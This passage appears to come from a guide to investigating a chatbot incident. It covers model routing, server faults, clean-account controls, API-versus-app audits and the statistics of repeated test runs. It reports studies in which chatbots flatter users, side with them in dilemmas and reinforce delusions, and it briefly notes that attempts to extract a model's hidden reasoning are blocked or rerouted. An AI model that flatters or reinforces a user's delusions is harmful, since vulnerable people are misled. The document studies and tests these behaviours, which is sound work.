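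An investigator shouldn't assume that the rules of ChatGPT or Claude apply to Gemini and Copilot. Gemini has a model menu, which TechRadar compared with ChatGPT's, but a menu choice alone doesn't establish which model wrote a reply. *ShareChat* reports that a model version could be read from Gemini's shared pages in 2025, so a shared link is worth saving as well as a screenshot. Wang and White's team tested six routers, including Microsoft's Azure router, but that router is a product for developers, so the results are poor evidence about Copilot. A Copilot user should photograph the selected mode and ask Microsoft which model answered.

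### Why rewording a test can change the model

Most per-user state stays the same while a tester tries different messages. Dana's custom instructions, for example, are the same whether she asks about her manager or about soup. But a router can choose a model based on the message, the earlier conversation and the account, so a tester who edits the message may also change which model responds.

For one account and one conversation, the chance of getting behaviour $y$ from message $x$ is

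$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_m P(m \mid x)\,P(y \mid m, x)$$

$m$ ranges over the models that might answer. The first factor on the right is the probability that the router picks that model, and the second is the probability that the model then shows the behaviour. Changing $x$ can change both probabilities.

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether Dana's blunt wording caused the resignation advice. The router sends her original question to a fast model 90% of the time and to a reasoning model 10% of the time. The fast model gives the advice in 20% of its replies and the reasoning model in 1%. The overall rate is

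$$0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.181$$

The investigator then tries a softer version: "I'm exhausted and can't cope. How should I talk to my manager?" The router treats this as a sign of distress and sends it to the reasoning model 80% of the time. Even if each model responds to the new wording exactly as it did to the old one, the rate falls to

$$0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.048$$

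In this example only the router is sensitive to tone, but the investigator, seeing the advice drop from 18% of replies to 5%, would probably conclude that the models are. Recording the model for every run would reveal the mistake, because each model would give the advice at the same rate for both versions.

Selecting one model by hand, where the menu allows it, removes much of this problem but changes what the test measures. If Dana used Auto, a test with the fast model selected shows how that model responds to her question, but not how often Auto users would get the advice. An investigator who needs to know both has to run a test with Auto as well.

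On Fable 5, an attempt to extract the model's summarized thinking may also send the conversation to another model. Someone who asks Claude to print its complete reasoning and then repeats the original question in the same chat may no longer be testing the same model. Opus 5 blocks such extraction attempts instead, but Anthropic says that an ordinary question such as "why did you do that?" does not cause a block.

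### The same model on different servers

Two requests to the same model with the same settings can produce different replies because different machines process them. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and aims for equal quality on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that reduced quality for some users in August and September 2025.

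The longest-lasting fault began on August 5. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could process a million tokens at once, and a routing error sent some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers, where users got worse replies. The error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers unintentionally misrouted many more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

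The damage was uneven because Anthropic used sticky routing, which tended to send a user's later requests to the same server as the earlier ones. Suppose that each user sent ten messages at the worst-hour rate of 16%. If the service had chosen a server afresh for every message, about 83% of users would have had at least one message go to the wrong server, and hardly anyone would have had all ten do so. With perfectly sticky routing, 16% of users would have had all ten messages go wrong and the rest would have had none. The total number of bad replies is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing one group would say Claude was broken while a much larger group would see nothing wrong.

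Sticky routing also weakens repeated tests. Fifty tries in one session may mostly reach the same server, so the earlier calculation that 149 clean tries would nearly rule out a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time no longer holds. Spreading the tries over several sessions, days and accounts helps, although Anthropic doesn't specify what event would have moved a user to another server.

On August 25, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on its TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply. A person who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

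The remaining fault was harder to find. Before drawing the next token, the software narrows the candidates to the most probable ones. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so this step has to combine results from many chips, and Anthropic used a fast approximation for it. In December 2024 its engineers had noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precisions and gave different results for which token ranked highest. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem. The workaround had been hiding a worse defect in the approximation, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

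The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were switched on. Batch size also mattered, so a user's result could in principle depend on how busy the server was. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution and switched to an exact method.

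Many users had complained since early August, but Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month because the first reports looked like normal variation. Its benchmarks didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like a random decline. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. In an incident like Dana's, pressing the thumbs-down button after saving the evidence may therefore let engineers inspect the conversation.

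A tester who used Claude through another company's cloud would probably not have seen any of these errors. The output corruption and the faulty approximation didn't affect those platforms. On Amazon Bedrock the routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004%. Anthropic began deploying a fix for the routing error on September 4 and finished on September 18, so a repeat test during those two weeks could have run with or without the fix.

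On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began to produce meaningless strings of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the fault to a new optimization whose low-level code gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations, which led the model to choose slightly wrong numbers when selecting tokens. OpenAI identified the cause within seven minutes of announcing its investigation and reported normal operation about seven and a half hours later. Two people with identical accounts who asked the same question that day could have received very different answers, because whether the text made sense depended on which machines produced it.

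Gibberish or stray foreign characters are more likely to come from a fault in text generation than from a memory or personality setting. Dana's reply was fluent and on topic, so this kind of corruption is unlikely to explain it. A routing error like Anthropic's is harder to rule out, because the only sign of it may be a bad answer.

### Finding out which model answered

The best evidence most users have of which model wrote a reply is the model field for that message in an export, or a label that the app attached to the reply. The model menu is weaker evidence because it shows the user's choice, which a safety check or a usage limit may have overridden. In a forum thread titled *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user complained that the app showed the label "GPT-5 used" after they chose the older model. The report is anecdotal, but it fits OpenAI's description of safety routing.

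OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT would correctly identify the active model when asked, but the safety router worked on one message at a time. A user could send a distressed message, get a reply from the safety model, and then ask, "Which model are you?" That neutral question might go back to the default model, whose correct answer could mislead the user about which model wrote the previous reply. Adding the question to the original message avoids the need for a second message but changes the message under test.

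| Sign | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Selection in the menu | What the user asked for | A fallback or safety switch may override it, and "Latest" changes meaning |
| Label or notice on the reply | A switch that the provider announced | Its absence doesn't rule out an unannounced change |
| Model field for the message in an export | The model recorded for that reply | It may be missing, and a name doesn't identify the settings or server |
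| Visible thinking trace | That the model did some reasoning | ChatGPT may show none when Instant switches and reasons only briefly |
| The chatbot's own answer | A lead to check | It may be wrong, or true only of the latest message |
| Speed and tone | A weak hint of a change | Load affects speed; memory and personality presets affect tone |
| The provider's log | Potentially the model, settings and server | Outsiders depend on what the company keeps and discloses |

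OpenAI described the missing thinking trace in a help page for GPT-5.5, and later versions may behave differently. Programmers who use Claude's API get clearer evidence of a safety switch than consumers, who have to rely on the notice in the app. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a code for the refusal and the policy area involved, and that Anthropic marks the reply when its servers retry the request on another model.

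Dana's export names a model for her reply, which is much more useful than the "Auto" on her screen. A tester can select that model, if the menu still offers it, and record the model label for each repeat. The tester still won't know how much reasoning the router allowed on November 10 or which server handled the message. Dana should ask the provider about both, and whether it recorded any fallback, safety switch or server fault at 21:42.

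## Building a clean-account control

The provider may take weeks to answer Dana's questions about her cohort, the router and the server, if it answers at all. In the meantime, an investigator can send the chatbot her original question from both her own account and a clean account, meaning one that never held stored personal state or has had it removed. If the resignation advice keeps appearing on her account but not on the clean one, something about her account probably contributes to it. Making the second account clean is hard because every available method leaves some state behind, and most add a new difference between the accounts.

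### Five ways to remove personal state

The details in the table apply to ChatGPT. Other services have similar options with different rules.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory switched off | Personalization from saved memories and past chats | Custom instructions, personality preset, the old chats themselves, plan, cohort, age category, limited safety context | Possible loss of evidence, because the switch can start a deletion |
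| Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Memory, custom instructions and plugins (links to other apps) | Plan, cohort, region, age category, limited safety context, possibly the personality preset | A chat that the tester can't reopen unless they save it |
| Logged-out use | Everything stored in the account | Approximate location, device, browser cookies | Possibly another model, other features and another experiment group |
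| New account | The affected account's history and settings | Network, device, approximate location | A new cohort, no track record, and perhaps a different plan or age category |
| API | Account state and most of the app around the model | Chance, differences between servers and, at best, the same model | A different system prompt or none, and usually no router or app tools |

Switching memory off or opening a temporary chat keeps the test on Dana's own account, so her plan, cohort and age category stay the same. If the advice disappears, those three can't explain the change. A new account replaces all three along with her memories, so any of the four could cause a different reply.

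Temporary chat is also less likely to destroy evidence than turning off memory. On accounts with a separate "Reference chat history" setting, turning it off makes OpenAI schedule the information it has drawn from past chats for deletion. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history". If Dana turned off either setting for a ten-minute test, the material the investigator wanted to study could be deleted.

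If an investigator suspects her custom instructions and not ChatGPT's memory, she can clear only the instructions. She then has to start a new chat, because OpenAI applies changed instructions only to future conversations. A project with project-only memory is another partial control. ChatGPT ignores memories and conversations from outside the project, but OpenAI warns that a change to this setting may take a few hours to work.

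### What "temporary chat" means

Two people who say they tested an incident in a temporary chat may have run different tests. When OpenAI introduced memory, it said that temporary chats wouldn't use it. On a help page for the macOS app, OpenAI calls a temporary chat a "blank slate" but says that ChatGPT still follows any custom instructions. Under that description, a temporary chat on Dana's account would omit her job offer but include her custom instructions, "Be blunt. Skip the disclaimers."

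On August 27, 2026, OpenAI began releasing an update that changed the rules for temporary chats. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user now chooses between two versions before sending the first message. A personalized temporary chat can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, while an unpersonalized one uses none of them. The release notes list unpersonalized as the default, but a tester should still photograph the setting, since nobody can change it after the conversation starts and a screenshot of the reply may not show it.

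Dana can test her account by alternating between personalized and unpersonalized temporary chats, with the same model selected, and counting how often each one produces the advice. Neither version creates or updates memories, so her twentieth attempt starts from nearly the same stored material as her first, although the background process may still revise her memory using older chats. If she is advised to resign only in the personalized chats, the cause is probably in her memories, instructions or plugins, or some combination of them, but this comparison can't show which.

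She should copy each reply before closing the chat and shouldn't press "save". Saving turns the conversation into an ordinary one, even if it began without personalization, and ChatGPT may then use it in later replies. A saved test called "Should I tell my manager I'm overworked?" could give ChatGPT a hint about her worries in the next test.

An unpersonalized chat can still include some history, because OpenAI's exception for limited safety context applies here too. The exception is unlikely to matter for a question about workload. For an incident involving suicide or violence, however, an investigator can't assume that an unpersonalized chat on the affected account is free of history, and should add a control on another account. Workspace restrictions also override the choice made in an individual chat. OpenAI doesn't say whether an unpersonalized chat ignores a personality preset, so the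 tester should set the preset to the default on every account.

### Why deletion is not a reset

To make her own account clean, Dana would have to delete the job offer everywhere it is stored, which may include the saved memory, the October chat in which she mentioned it, the memory summary, an offer letter in her file library and an email in a connected mailbox. Deleting the chat doesn't remove the saved memory, and if she deletes only the saved memory, ChatGPT may learn about the offer again from the chat. OpenAI advises users to remove the information from every source, including archived chats, and says that deletions and memory updates can take time to spread through its systems.

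The "Delete and turn off memory" button deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and switches memory off. It leaves past chats in place, and the chatbot can form new memories from them if Dana switches memory on again.

OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, but that doesn't mean the model still reads the deleted entries. It may also take up to 30 days to remove what ChatGPT has learned from past chats. This second delay is more of a problem for a tester, because OpenAI doesn't promise that the information will stop affecting replies on a particular day. Jarin and colleagues could still get some deleted attributes out of ChatGPT after 48 hours.

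Waiting out the full period creates another confound. If Dana deleted everything on November 11 and tested again on December 11, the chatbot's memory of her would probably be gone, but the company might also have changed the model, the system prompt and the router. If she then got a normal reply, she couldn't tell which change had fixed the problem, and she couldn't restore the old account to check. Deletion is therefore a poor test on an affected account and makes more sense on a spare one, where the tester can first ask an open question, such as "What do you know about my work?", to check for remaining memories.

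### A new account is a new user

A new account has nothing left over from Dana's history, but it isn't neutral, because the service still has to make assumptions about its holder. ChatGPT may apply its teen protections when it has little information about the person's age. Claude's safety checks use signals of account trust, and a new account has had little time to build any. A company may also run some experiments only on new signups.

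The account also gets a new identifier and therefore a new group assignment in each experiment. Suppose Dana's advice came from a system prompt that the provider was testing on 5% of accounts. A new account has a 5% chance of landing in the same group, so if an investigator opens three, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. Usually all three would give ordinary advice, and the investigator could easily but wrongly blame her memories.

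A volunteer's older account can be a better match for Dana's than a new one because it has a comparable age, a payment history and a settled age category. Using an unpersonalized temporary chat keeps the volunteer's memories and instructions out of the test, though the account still has its own cohorts. Testing both a new account and an older one helps separate the effects of using a new account from the effects of using an account other than Dana's.

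If memory is on, an ordinary test chat in a new account can also affect later replies. The tester should turn memory off before the first message or use only unpersonalized temporary chats. With chat history on, ChatGPT may also use the account name when relevant, so a name like "Resignation Test 2" could give it a clue about the test.

### How far API results differ from the app

Testing through the API removes hidden personal state, because a request contains only what the tester puts in it. But it also leaves out much of the product, and two studies suggest that this omission can matter as much as the personal state.

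Kirgis and colleagues tested the API under favourable conditions, using two models that OpenAI offered specifically to match ChatGPT. OpenAI described one as pointing to "the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". For the app, they opened new accounts with Plus subscriptions and held every conversation in a temporary chat. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user open to strange ideas. Research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

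Each combination of model and access route got the same 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and signs of mania. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, including flattering the user and reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, including pushing back and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

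| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than in the app, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 looked somewhat better through the API. At the start of a conversation, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API than in the app, but after the fifteenth turn it did each about equally in both. Using the API to check a screenshot of GPT-4o's first reply would therefore have been particularly misleading.

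Even if OpenAI was right that the models were the same, the app could differ in its system prompt, tools, safety filters and routing. A provider can also store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, which can change replies. The study can't separate these causes. It has only 14 conversations per combination, and the two assistants' grades correlated only moderately (0.41). Kimi K2 also wrote each new message in response to the chatbot's last one, so the conversations diverged after the opening message.

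An investigator who has Dana's transcript can avoid that last problem by using the API to supply both sides of the earlier conversation word for word and request only the final reply again. In the app, the investigator can retype Dana's 12 messages, but the chatbot will answer them differently. Each method reproduces something the other doesn't, so a long conversation justifies using both.

The interface audit by Wang and colleagues is much broader. Between March 6 and May 24, 2026, they sent identical questions through the API and the web apps of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They tested seven systems, each a particular model or mode in a particular app, on nine benchmarks. Six benchmarks covered general ability, and the other three covered social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy. Each system answered every question five times through the API and five times through the app.

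Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the apps, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven systems did better through the API, by between 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Results were also more repeatable, with two API runs agreeing on whether an answer was right or wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the apps. The scores of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant, both tested through the API, differed by 4.5 points on average, so moving from the API to the app can change a result about as much as moving to another version of the model.

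Individual results varied widely around the averages. On WinoGrande, a test of working out which person or thing a sentence refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app. But on the social bias test, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 2.5 points higher in the app. The seven systems also ranked differently through the API and in the app, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between the rankings.

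The sycophancy test is the closest to Dana's problem. Each item pairs a personal dilemma from Reddit, in which readers judged the writer to be in the right, with a reversed version in which the writer is in the wrong. A model fails if it sides with the writer both times. The systems passed 79.1% of the time through the API and 67.2% in the apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the time through the API and 44.2% in the app.

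In this audit, the apps usually sided with the user more than the API did, while Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o more harmful through the API. The direction of the difference depends on the model and the behaviour, so a tester can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. Even a hundred sensible answers to Dana's question through the API would be weak evidence about what the app told her.

Adjusting the API doesn't reliably make its results match the app's. Changing the sampling settings, such as temperature, had no statistically significant effect on accuracy in any of eight trials, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight. Adding a publicly circulating system prompt sometimes made the match much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a scene, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.3% in the app, 88.3% through the plain API,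 and 63.0% through the API with the added prompt.

Two features of the audit limit its use for consumer incidents. Its ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan, which can have different models, memory defaults and administrator settings from a personal account. The Claude and Gemini accounts were on ordinary paid plans. The paper is also inconsistent about whether questions shared a conversation. Its main text says every question got a fresh chat, but Appendix H.2 says the main runs of the social bias test sent all 200 questions in one browser session, so later questions arrived with conversation history. An extra check suggests this made little difference to that test. With a separate conversation for each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1%, compared with 84.0% in the shared session, and ChatGPT Instant scored 93.7%, compared with 93.9%. The check didn't cover the other systems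 or benchmarks.

### Sending the same question from matched accounts

The method for a fair comparison in the app predates chatbots. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues extended their 2013 study, which was published when people worried that Google was quietly personalizing results. They had to separate personalization from the kinds of noise that also affect chatbot tests: updates between two searches, data centres with slightly different contents, the user's location, and experiments run by the company.

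They dealt with this by varying one feature and keeping everything else the same. To test whether gender mattered, for example, they created accounts that differed only in the gender on the profile. All the accounts ran the same search at the same moment from neighbouring internet addresses. Their software used the ordinary search page, because search APIs sometimes returned different results. It also waited 11 minutes between searches, since a search for "hawaii" followed at once by one for "urban outfitters" brought up the clothing chain's shops in Hawaii. This carry-over also affected people without an account, so logging out did not prevent it.

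For Dana's incident, the same approach leads to the following procedure.

1. Take the plan, region, language, device, app version and model from her record, and match them on each clean account. Select the model by hand if the menu allows it, and select it again in every new chat. If she used Auto, run a separate comparison with Auto. On paid personal ChatGPT plans, OpenAI can still switch the model for safety reasons.
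2. Connect all the devices to the same network, but don't assume that this settles the location. When Hannák's team sent real users' searches through one shared address, Google still returned shops near some users' homes. ChatGPT's security history lists the time, approximate location and device of each sign-in, so a tester can check whether the accounts look alike. Match the devices' clocks too, because ChatGPT can now take the user's local time into account.
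3. Create a new browser profile for each account. A profile keeps its own cookies and stored site data, so one account can't pick up traces of another. A new tab in the same profile doesn't do this.
4. Turn off web search and other tools on all accounts, unless Dana's reply used them. Wang's team couldn't turn off search in Gemini, so they began every prompt with a request not to use it, both in the app and through the API.
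5. Enter the message in the same way everywhere. One of the apps in the audit turned long pasted text into a file attachment, which gives the model a different kind of input. Wang's team had their software fill in the message box directly instead.
6. Open a new chat on every account, prepare the message, and send it from all of them within a few seconds. The audit's software held each session back until all the others were ready. Two people counting down on a phone call can do much the same.
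7. Swap the accounts between devices and testers from one round to the next. Otherwise a faulty laptop or a careless typist could look like an effect of the account.
8. Save every reply, including refusals, and decide beforehand when to retry. Wang's team kept refusals as answers and sent a question again only when the app had failed to finish replying after ten minutes.

Sending the messages at the same moment protects against changes the provider makes for everyone. The messages may still reach different versions if a gradual release has reached one account and not another.

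Wang and colleagues also explain how they handled each of the nine layers in a request's route. Readers can use their list to check how much a careful outsider can control.

| Layer | What the audit did | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sent identical plain text without attachments | Little |
| Account and routing | Used one network, one plan per provider and the same visible settings; rotated accounts | Experiments and hidden routing |
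| User's context | Turned off memory and other personalization; used fresh browser profiles | Session signals, and possibly earlier turns |
| Provider's instructions | Tried public system prompts through the API | The wording actually in use |
| Sampling and reasoning | Varied the settings available through the API | The app's own settings |
| Servers | Sent requests together and limited their rate | Batching, caching and hardware |
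| Model | Matched the published names | The exact version |
| Tools | Turned them off, or asked Gemini not to search | Whether Gemini always complied |
| Display | Removed formatting before scoring | Filters that act before the reply appears |

Some of these gaps are smaller in a comparison between two accounts in the same app. Dana's account and a clean account on her plan may well share a system prompt, sampling settings and display rules, even though nobody outside the company can read them. An API test lacks this advantage.

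### Checking the test itself

Interpreting a difference between Dana's account and a clean one requires knowing how much two clean accounts differ from each other. An A/A comparison measures this. Hannák's team included one in every experiment by setting up two accounts identically. In the gender test, they used one male account, one marked "other" and two female accounts, so any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise.

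They used the same idea to measure personalization among 200 real Google users and 100 Bing users. Whenever a participant's browser ran a search, the researchers' software ran it from two fresh accounts as well. They then subtracted the ordinary disagreement from the total:

$$\text{personalization} = D(\text{user}, \text{control}_1) - D(\text{control}_1, \text{control}_2)$$

Here $D$ is the share of results that differ between two accounts. The remainder was 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing. Without the subtraction, the researchers would have counted differences caused by experiments and slow updates as personalization.

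Suppose Dana's account produces the resignation advice in 18% of replies, while two matched clean accounts produce it in 2% and 6% (all three figures are invented). The clean accounts should be the same, so the 4-point difference between them is noise. Dana's account differs from the first clean account by 16 points, well above that noise. If her account had produced the advice in 7% of replies, the difference would have been 5 points, barely larger than the noise. The number of replies needed to trust such percentages requires a separate calculation.

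The interface audit compared three accounts per provider, an A/A comparison for chatbots, and found no statistically reliable differences. But the highest and lowest ChatGPT accounts were 3.2 points apart, more than the 2.5-point difference between API and app for GPT-5.3 Instant on the same test. A tester who used only one account for each route could therefore have found a 2.5-point gap even if the routes did not differ.

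The amount of noise also depends on what the tester measures. In one of Hannák's pilot tests, two identically configured browsers got almost the same search results, but often in a different order. Two clean chatbot accounts might likewise agree on whether Dana should resign but differ in tone. In the A/A comparison, the tester should therefore measure the behaviour shown in the screenshot rather than general similarity.

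An A/A comparison that finds no difference doesn't rule out a rare cohort. If an experiment covers 5% of accounts, two random accounts fall into different groups only 9.5% of the time. Even ten random accounts include both groups only about 40% of the time. The comparison shows how much ordinary accounts vary, but it may not include an account like Dana's.

The opposite mistake is to find no difference because the test couldn't have detected one. The account's memory may have been off, the service may not have processed the new information yet, or the tester may have opened an unpersonalized chat by accident. To check for this, the tester plants a known memory in a spare account on the same plan, never Dana's, by telling it something distinctive, such as "Remember that I start a new job at a lighthouse in Maine on January 4." After confirming that the service has stored this, the tester asks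 in a personalized chat, "Help me plan my work for the next three months," and asks the clean account the same question at the same time.

| Account with the planted memory | Clean account | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the lighthouse | Doesn't mention it | The test can detect a memory of this kind |
| Doesn't mention it | Doesn't mention it | The memory isn't reaching the model, or isn't affecting this answer |
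| Mentions it | Mentions it | The clean account isn't clean, or the tester gave the fact away |

One reply isn't enough, because ChatGPT may use a relevant memory in some replies and not in others. If the planted memory never appears, the tester can ask directly what new job the user has mentioned. If the answer is correct, the service can retrieve the fact but didn't use it for the first question. If the answer is wrong, the test isn't ready, and a negative result on Dana's question would be weak evidence about memory.

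The planted fact should also enter by the same route as the suspected one. A message that begins "Remember that" is likely to create a saved memory. If the investigator thinks the advice came from chat-history memory, the tester should instead mention the lighthouse in passing during ordinary conversations and wait for the background process to pick it up. A lighthouse is easier to spot in a reply than a change in attitude. A second trial, in which the tester mentions an invented job offer and then asks Dana's actual question, comes closer to the effect under investigation.

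Hannák's team found measurable personalization from being logged in and from the location of the user's IP address, but none from the age, gender or search history they had given their accounts. They never planted a memory, but the location result served a similar purpose because it showed that their set-up could detect personalization. This makes the failure to detect an effect of age more convincing than if every test had come back negative.

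### Whether a clean account resembles anyone

One objection to a clean account is that it doesn't represent real users, who have habits, old conversations and forgotten instructions. In the 800-user study by Wang and colleagues, real accounts received more varied recommendations than requests without a history did. A company that tests only fresh accounts could miss a fault that appears after months of use.

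Long conversations make the problem worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbot claims of sentience were much more common in the longer conversations. It is unclear from the logs whether length weakened the safeguards or these topics kept people talking. Either way, testing one message in a clean chat would have missed most of what happened to them. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory can also help reinforce delusions, but they couldn't test this because they used temporary chats on new accounts.

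Clean accounts are unlike most users' accounts, so they can't show that a product is safe or that a fault is rare. For example, nobody can use three accounts that have never discussed a career to estimate how often users receive bad career advice. This limitation matters less when the question is why Dana received bad advice. The clean account is then a baseline, and it only has to resemble hers in everything except the stored state under test. If the advice appears as often on the clean account as on hers, her history isn't needed to explain it.

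Hannák's study of real users suggests a way to include both real and clean accounts. Dana can stay on a call with an investigator and send her question while two testers send it from matched clean accounts. Her account has everything the service has accumulated about her, and the other two show what happens without it. The testers should also replay her earlier messages, so that the clean accounts leave out her stored data but not the conversation that led to her question.

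Wang and colleagues warn that a platform's terms of service may restrict automated use of its website, even for research. They sent no more than 150 questions in any three-hour window and stopped for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit. They also released their software with guidance for responsible use, but the release doesn't give anyone else permission to run it on a particular service.

Most incident investigations don't need automation. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, research assistants copied and pasted 560 replies from the ChatGPT app. Investigators should check the rules on holding several accounts before they open any, and ask volunteers to use their own accounts where possible. Nobody should run a script on Dana's account, because if the provider suspended it, she could lose access to the memories, settings and conversation that the investigation depends on.

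## Comparing accounts and finding the cause

Once the matched accounts are ready, the investigator can begin the runs. A run here means sending Dana's question once, under stated conditions, and getting one reply. The investigator should choose the number of runs and define "resignation advice" before the first one, because someone who keeps trying until the advice appears will usually get it. If it turns up in 2% of replies for everybody, 100 runs have an 87% chance of producing it at least once. Dana's original reply doesn't count as a run, because it is the reason for testing her account.

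Whoever sorts the replies shouldn't know which account produced them. Sorting errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. When Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 answers by hand, mostly ones that their software had marked wrong or unreadable, they found 17 mistakes, or 1.3%. Errors at that rate hardly affect a count of 8 in 20, but they could produce most of the apparent cases of a behaviour that really occurs once in 200 replies.

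### What zero occurrences rule out

Suppose a clean account gives sensible advice 20 times out of 20. If the true rate of resignation advice on that account is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the advice appeared in none of 20 runs, the upper bound on its rate is about 14%, with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 runs would be more than 95%.

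| Runs without the behaviour | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same result. A single failed attempt, the most common kind of test after a viral screenshot, rules out almost nothing. The fifty strangers' failures together rule out more, but even if the strangers were a random sample of users, the rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

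### Why more accounts can be better than more runs

The bound from 100 runs on one clean account applies only to that account. If Dana's advice came from an experiment that covers 5% of accounts, repeated runs on an account outside the experiment might never reproduce it. With three new accounts, there is an 86% chance that none is in the experiment. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 new accounts, or 299 if the experiment covers 1% of accounts.

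Those figures assume that an account in the cohort always gives the advice. If it does so in only 20% of replies, one run per account would catch it on 1% of accounts, so the investigator would again need 299 accounts. With five runs on each, 88 accounts would be enough, but the total would be 440 runs. It is therefore better to ask many people for one run each if volunteers are easy to recruit, and otherwise to ask fewer people for several runs each.

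Repeated runs on one account share its memory, its cohort and perhaps its server, so they tend to agree with each other. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, here called $\rho$. It is 0 if runs on the same account are no more alike than runs on different accounts, and 1 if every run on an account gives the same result. With $k$ accounts and $m$ runs on each, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

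$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Five accounts with 20 runs each make 100 runs. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the denominator is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the 100 runs give about as much information as 15 independent runs. If none of them produced the advice, the highest plausible average rate across accounts would be roughly 18%, compared with 3% if all 100 runs were independent. The conversion is approximate because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average, not a count of zero.

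Spreading the same 100 runs over 20 accounts gives about as much information as 45 independent runs. Adding runs to the original five accounts hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would give less information than 17 independent runs. The within-account correlation of 0.3 is invented, and an investigator will seldom know the real value beforehand. If the occurrences cluster on one or two accounts, the correlation is high.

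Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, faced the same problem when testing how well models predict people's ratings from their past ones. Gupta had 6,160 ratings to predict but treated the 400 users as the independent observations. Wang and colleagues covered 800 users but collected only one reply per prompt for each, so their study can't show whether a user who got an unusual answer would have got it again.

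### Testing two accounts against each other

Suppose Dana's account gives the resignation advice in 8 of 20 runs and a matched clean account gives it in none of 20. Fisher's exact test measures how surprising this split would be if both accounts had the same rate. It takes the 8 occurrences as given and asks how often chance alone would put all of them among Dana's 20 runs:

$$\frac{\binom{20}{8}}{\binom{40}{8}} = \frac{125{,}970}{76{,}904{,}685} \approx 0.0016$$

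The opposite split, with all 8 on the clean account, would be just as unlikely, so the two-sided probability, or p-value, is about 0.003. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Dana's account | Clean account | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.003 |
| 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.047 |
| 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.11 |
| 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.065 |

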